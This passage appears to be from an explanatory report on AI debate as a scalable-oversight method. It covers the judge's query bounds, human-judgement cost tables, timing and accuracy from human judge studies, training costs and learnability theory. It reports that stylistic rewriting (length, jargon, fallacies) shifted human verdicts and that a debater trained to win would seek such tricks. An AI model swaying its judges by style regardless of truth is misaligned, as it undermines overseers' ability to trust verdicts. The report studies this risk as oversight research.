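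The judge can't do much better than this. A judge who reads 20 bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, could look in at most 1,048,575 different places across all possible bit values. If the answer can depend on any of 1,048,576 bits, the judge would never check at least one of them, so 21 bits is the minimum. Letting the judge pick places at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers the minimum by only a few bits.

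The general theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, because the ordinary debate comes first and the honest side has to play it perfectly. The 23-bit example needs much less, since each debater only has to run the million-step computation. It is an open question whether the judge can still read only a logarithmic number of bits on harder problems when the debaters have limited computing power. Nobody has tested whether debates between language models come close to these figures.

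### Why bits are not minutes

Twenty of the 23 bits encode a step number, which a computer can look up. A person would see three values and check a single AND or OR. Twenty-three bits is less than three characters of ordinary text, at eight bits per character.

Steps in a real argument are rarely that simple. In the pull request example, the judge also gives a one-bit answer about whether the production system runs the documented version of the library, but to do so the judge has to know what the library is, which system counts as production and where to find its version number. In the theorem, everyone also knows which earlier values a step depends on, while debaters arguing in words may disagree about that. A step taken out of context can also have two meanings, as in the iceberg debate.

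The general theorem is also hard to apply to human judges, because Alice can write out the judge's working only if the judge follows a known procedure, and nobody can write out how a person decides whether a study is convincing. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves open what happens when the judge is a large language model or when the protocol has to ask for human judgements. For now, the logarithmic bound is best read as describing where the judge has to look, since it doesn't measure how hard it is to understand what is there.

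### Where the saved effort goes

The number of questions people have to judge is closer to what a developer pays for. The next table uses the argument about published papers, with 99 subclaims at each of three levels, 66 of them claimed to be true. It assumes that people always answer the same question the same way.

| Method | Human judgements | Work for the models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading every leaf | 970,299 | None |
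| Doubly-efficient debate | 1 | Alice writes out 970,299 leaves and Bob checks them |
| Sampled claims | About 190 | Alice answers about 56,000 subclaims |
| Committed record (Chen and colleagues) | About 400 | One model answers 970,299 leaves and proves that its conclusion follows |

Doubly-efficient debate reduces the judge's work the most, but it doesn't reduce the debaters' work, which Li and colleagues call infeasible in most cases. It needs only one judgement if answers are consistent, but about 20 million if judgements vary from person to person.

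Prover-estimator debate doesn't fit in this table because, with 99 subclaims, the bound on the estimator's work contains a factor with 90 digits. In the smaller example, with three subclaims and six levels, a person judges one claim per debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound on the computation for a whole debate contains d³ because the estimator has to work in every round. Ignoring constants and the length of the question, that bound is about 13 billion calls to the prover for the example's 729-leaf tree.

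None of these figures comes from an experiment with people. Li and colleagues ran no experiments, and Guan and Hou tested prover-estimator debate with models as judges. In market making, the judge is meant to read every argument, but there are no measurements of that judging because the large test of market making had no separate judge.

### How much people read

Michael and colleagues' 2023 study is still one of the most detailed records of what human judges read. Nineteen people, most of them members of a university debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. The questions were about science fiction stories that the judge hadn't read. Judges could end a session whenever they liked, and each extra round slightly lowered their score. The researchers also ran sessions with GPT-4 as the debaters or the consultant. The total length is the product of the two averages before it:

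| Session | Rounds | Characters per round | Total characters | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 2.7 | 1,319 | About 3,600 | 84% |
| Consultancy with a person | 4.0 | 1,004 | About 4,000 | 74% |
| Debate between GPT-4 copies | 3.8 | 1,188 | About 4,500 | 78% |
| Consultancy with GPT-4 | 4.2 | 926 | About 3,900 | 80% |

Michael and colleagues describe debates between people as 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. Two debaters together write more per round than one consultant does, so the judge had only about 11% less argument to read. The reduction in quoted text was larger, with quotations revealing 3.5% of the story in debates and 5.8% in consultancies. When GPT-4 did the arguing, debates were longer than consultancies and no more accurate, which suggests that the savings depended on skilled debaters as well as on the rules.

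The study also measured how far each session moved the judge towards the right answer, counting a move from even odds to certainty as one bit. A debate between people moved the judge by about 0.24 bits on average, partly because a confident mistake lowers the average by much more than a correct verdict raises it. The judge in these debates read text that would take up about 28,000 bits on a computer, whereas the theorem's judge reads 23 bits and is always right.

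Stopping early saved effort but was risky. In a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong, they had decided after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Another round might not have helped, though. Elasky and colleagues found that, with model judges, most of the benefit came from the critic's first assessment.

### How many minutes a verdict takes

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) timed 68 people as they judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half of the judges were sceptical of mainstream views on the disease. Copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, and the judge could question them. A session took about 11 minutes on average, counting debates and consultancies together.

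Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% on their initial guesses to 70.1% after debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy, with 448 sessions of each. At 11 minutes each, the debates took about 82 hours and produced about 31 more correct verdicts than the initial guesses, which is more than two and a half hours of judging for each additional correct verdict.

Ordinary preference labelling is no slower. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took about seven minutes to read two long answers and choose the better one. Wen and colleagues' participants spent 10 to 18 minutes on each question, whether they were answering it or critiquing critiques. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but none of these studies shows that debate reduces the time per verdict. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate produced more accurate verdicts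 in about the same time.

Even a judge who takes the time to read a debate can be swayed by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had two models argue over who was guilty in a detective story. They rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, to use jargon or logical fallacies, or to keep returning to a first impression. Each of 369 people read one six-turn debate in a session planned to take 15 minutes. Participants couldn't skip ahead, and the researchers excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute. The rewriting still shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not that side was right.

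The researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one model judge, so an average debater's style might matter less than these results suggest. But a debater trained to win would look for such tricks. The shift was clear only when the researchers combined all four kinds of rewriting, so the study can't show whether length alone was persuasive. If it is, a debater could win votes with long arguments that also waste the judge's time. Word limits guard against both the wasted time and any advantage from length.

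Experiments with paid judges also take extra people and time. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people but kept 507 responses after exclusions. The group discussions in their study could add up to 40 minutes of judging time to a single debate, but they didn't improve accuracy.

### How many debates training needs

People would have needed about 9,400 hours to judge Wells and colleagues' 51,200 debates at 11 minutes each. At the $18 an hour that Liu and colleagues paid, that would cost about $170,000. Collecting eight votes on every debate, as Kenton and colleagues did with their model judge, would raise the cost to about $1.4 million. A large AI company could afford this, but the money would cover judging for only 100 training steps on competition maths problems.

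Debate can also need more verdicts than training without an opponent, because some verdicts go towards training the critic. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, this was one reason Alice took longer to reach her best accuracy.

A protocol that asks people one question per debate can still need many debates. In the earlier prover-estimator example with ten subclaims and two rounds, an honest prover earns 0.001 per debate and a dishonest one earns zero on average. The dishonest prover's reward typically varies by about 0.1 between debates. A developer would need about 43,000 debates to estimate its average precisely enough for the 0.001 difference to be twice the standard error. Even at one minute per question, judging would take about 720 hours.

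*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* studies this fourth measure directly. In its model, the debaters don't know how the judge decides, but they know a set of possible judges that includes the real one. In each round, they get a new question, propose an answer, argue about it and learn the verdict, but never the correct answer. The paper measures success by how many wrong answers they propose across all rounds.

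On some problems, debaters who cooperate learn to answer correctly after a fixed number of mistakes, but debaters who each try to win never do. Debaters may learn nothing new about the judge from an argument that wins the current debate, whereas cooperating debaters can choose arguments whose verdicts rule out as many hypotheses about the judge as possible. The model assumes that both debaters want to find the truth, so this result doesn't show that cooperation is safer.

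Wrong verdicts can multiply a learner's mistakes. For any fixed number d greater than one, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. Suppose d is 10 and judges get 100 of 10,000 debates wrong. The learner could propose about 1,000 wrong answers, give or take a constant factor. With ordinary labelled examples and the same number of wrong labels, a good learning method would make little more than 100 mistakes on a comparable problem. If judges save time by reading less carefully, each extra wrong verdict could therefore cause many mistakes in training.
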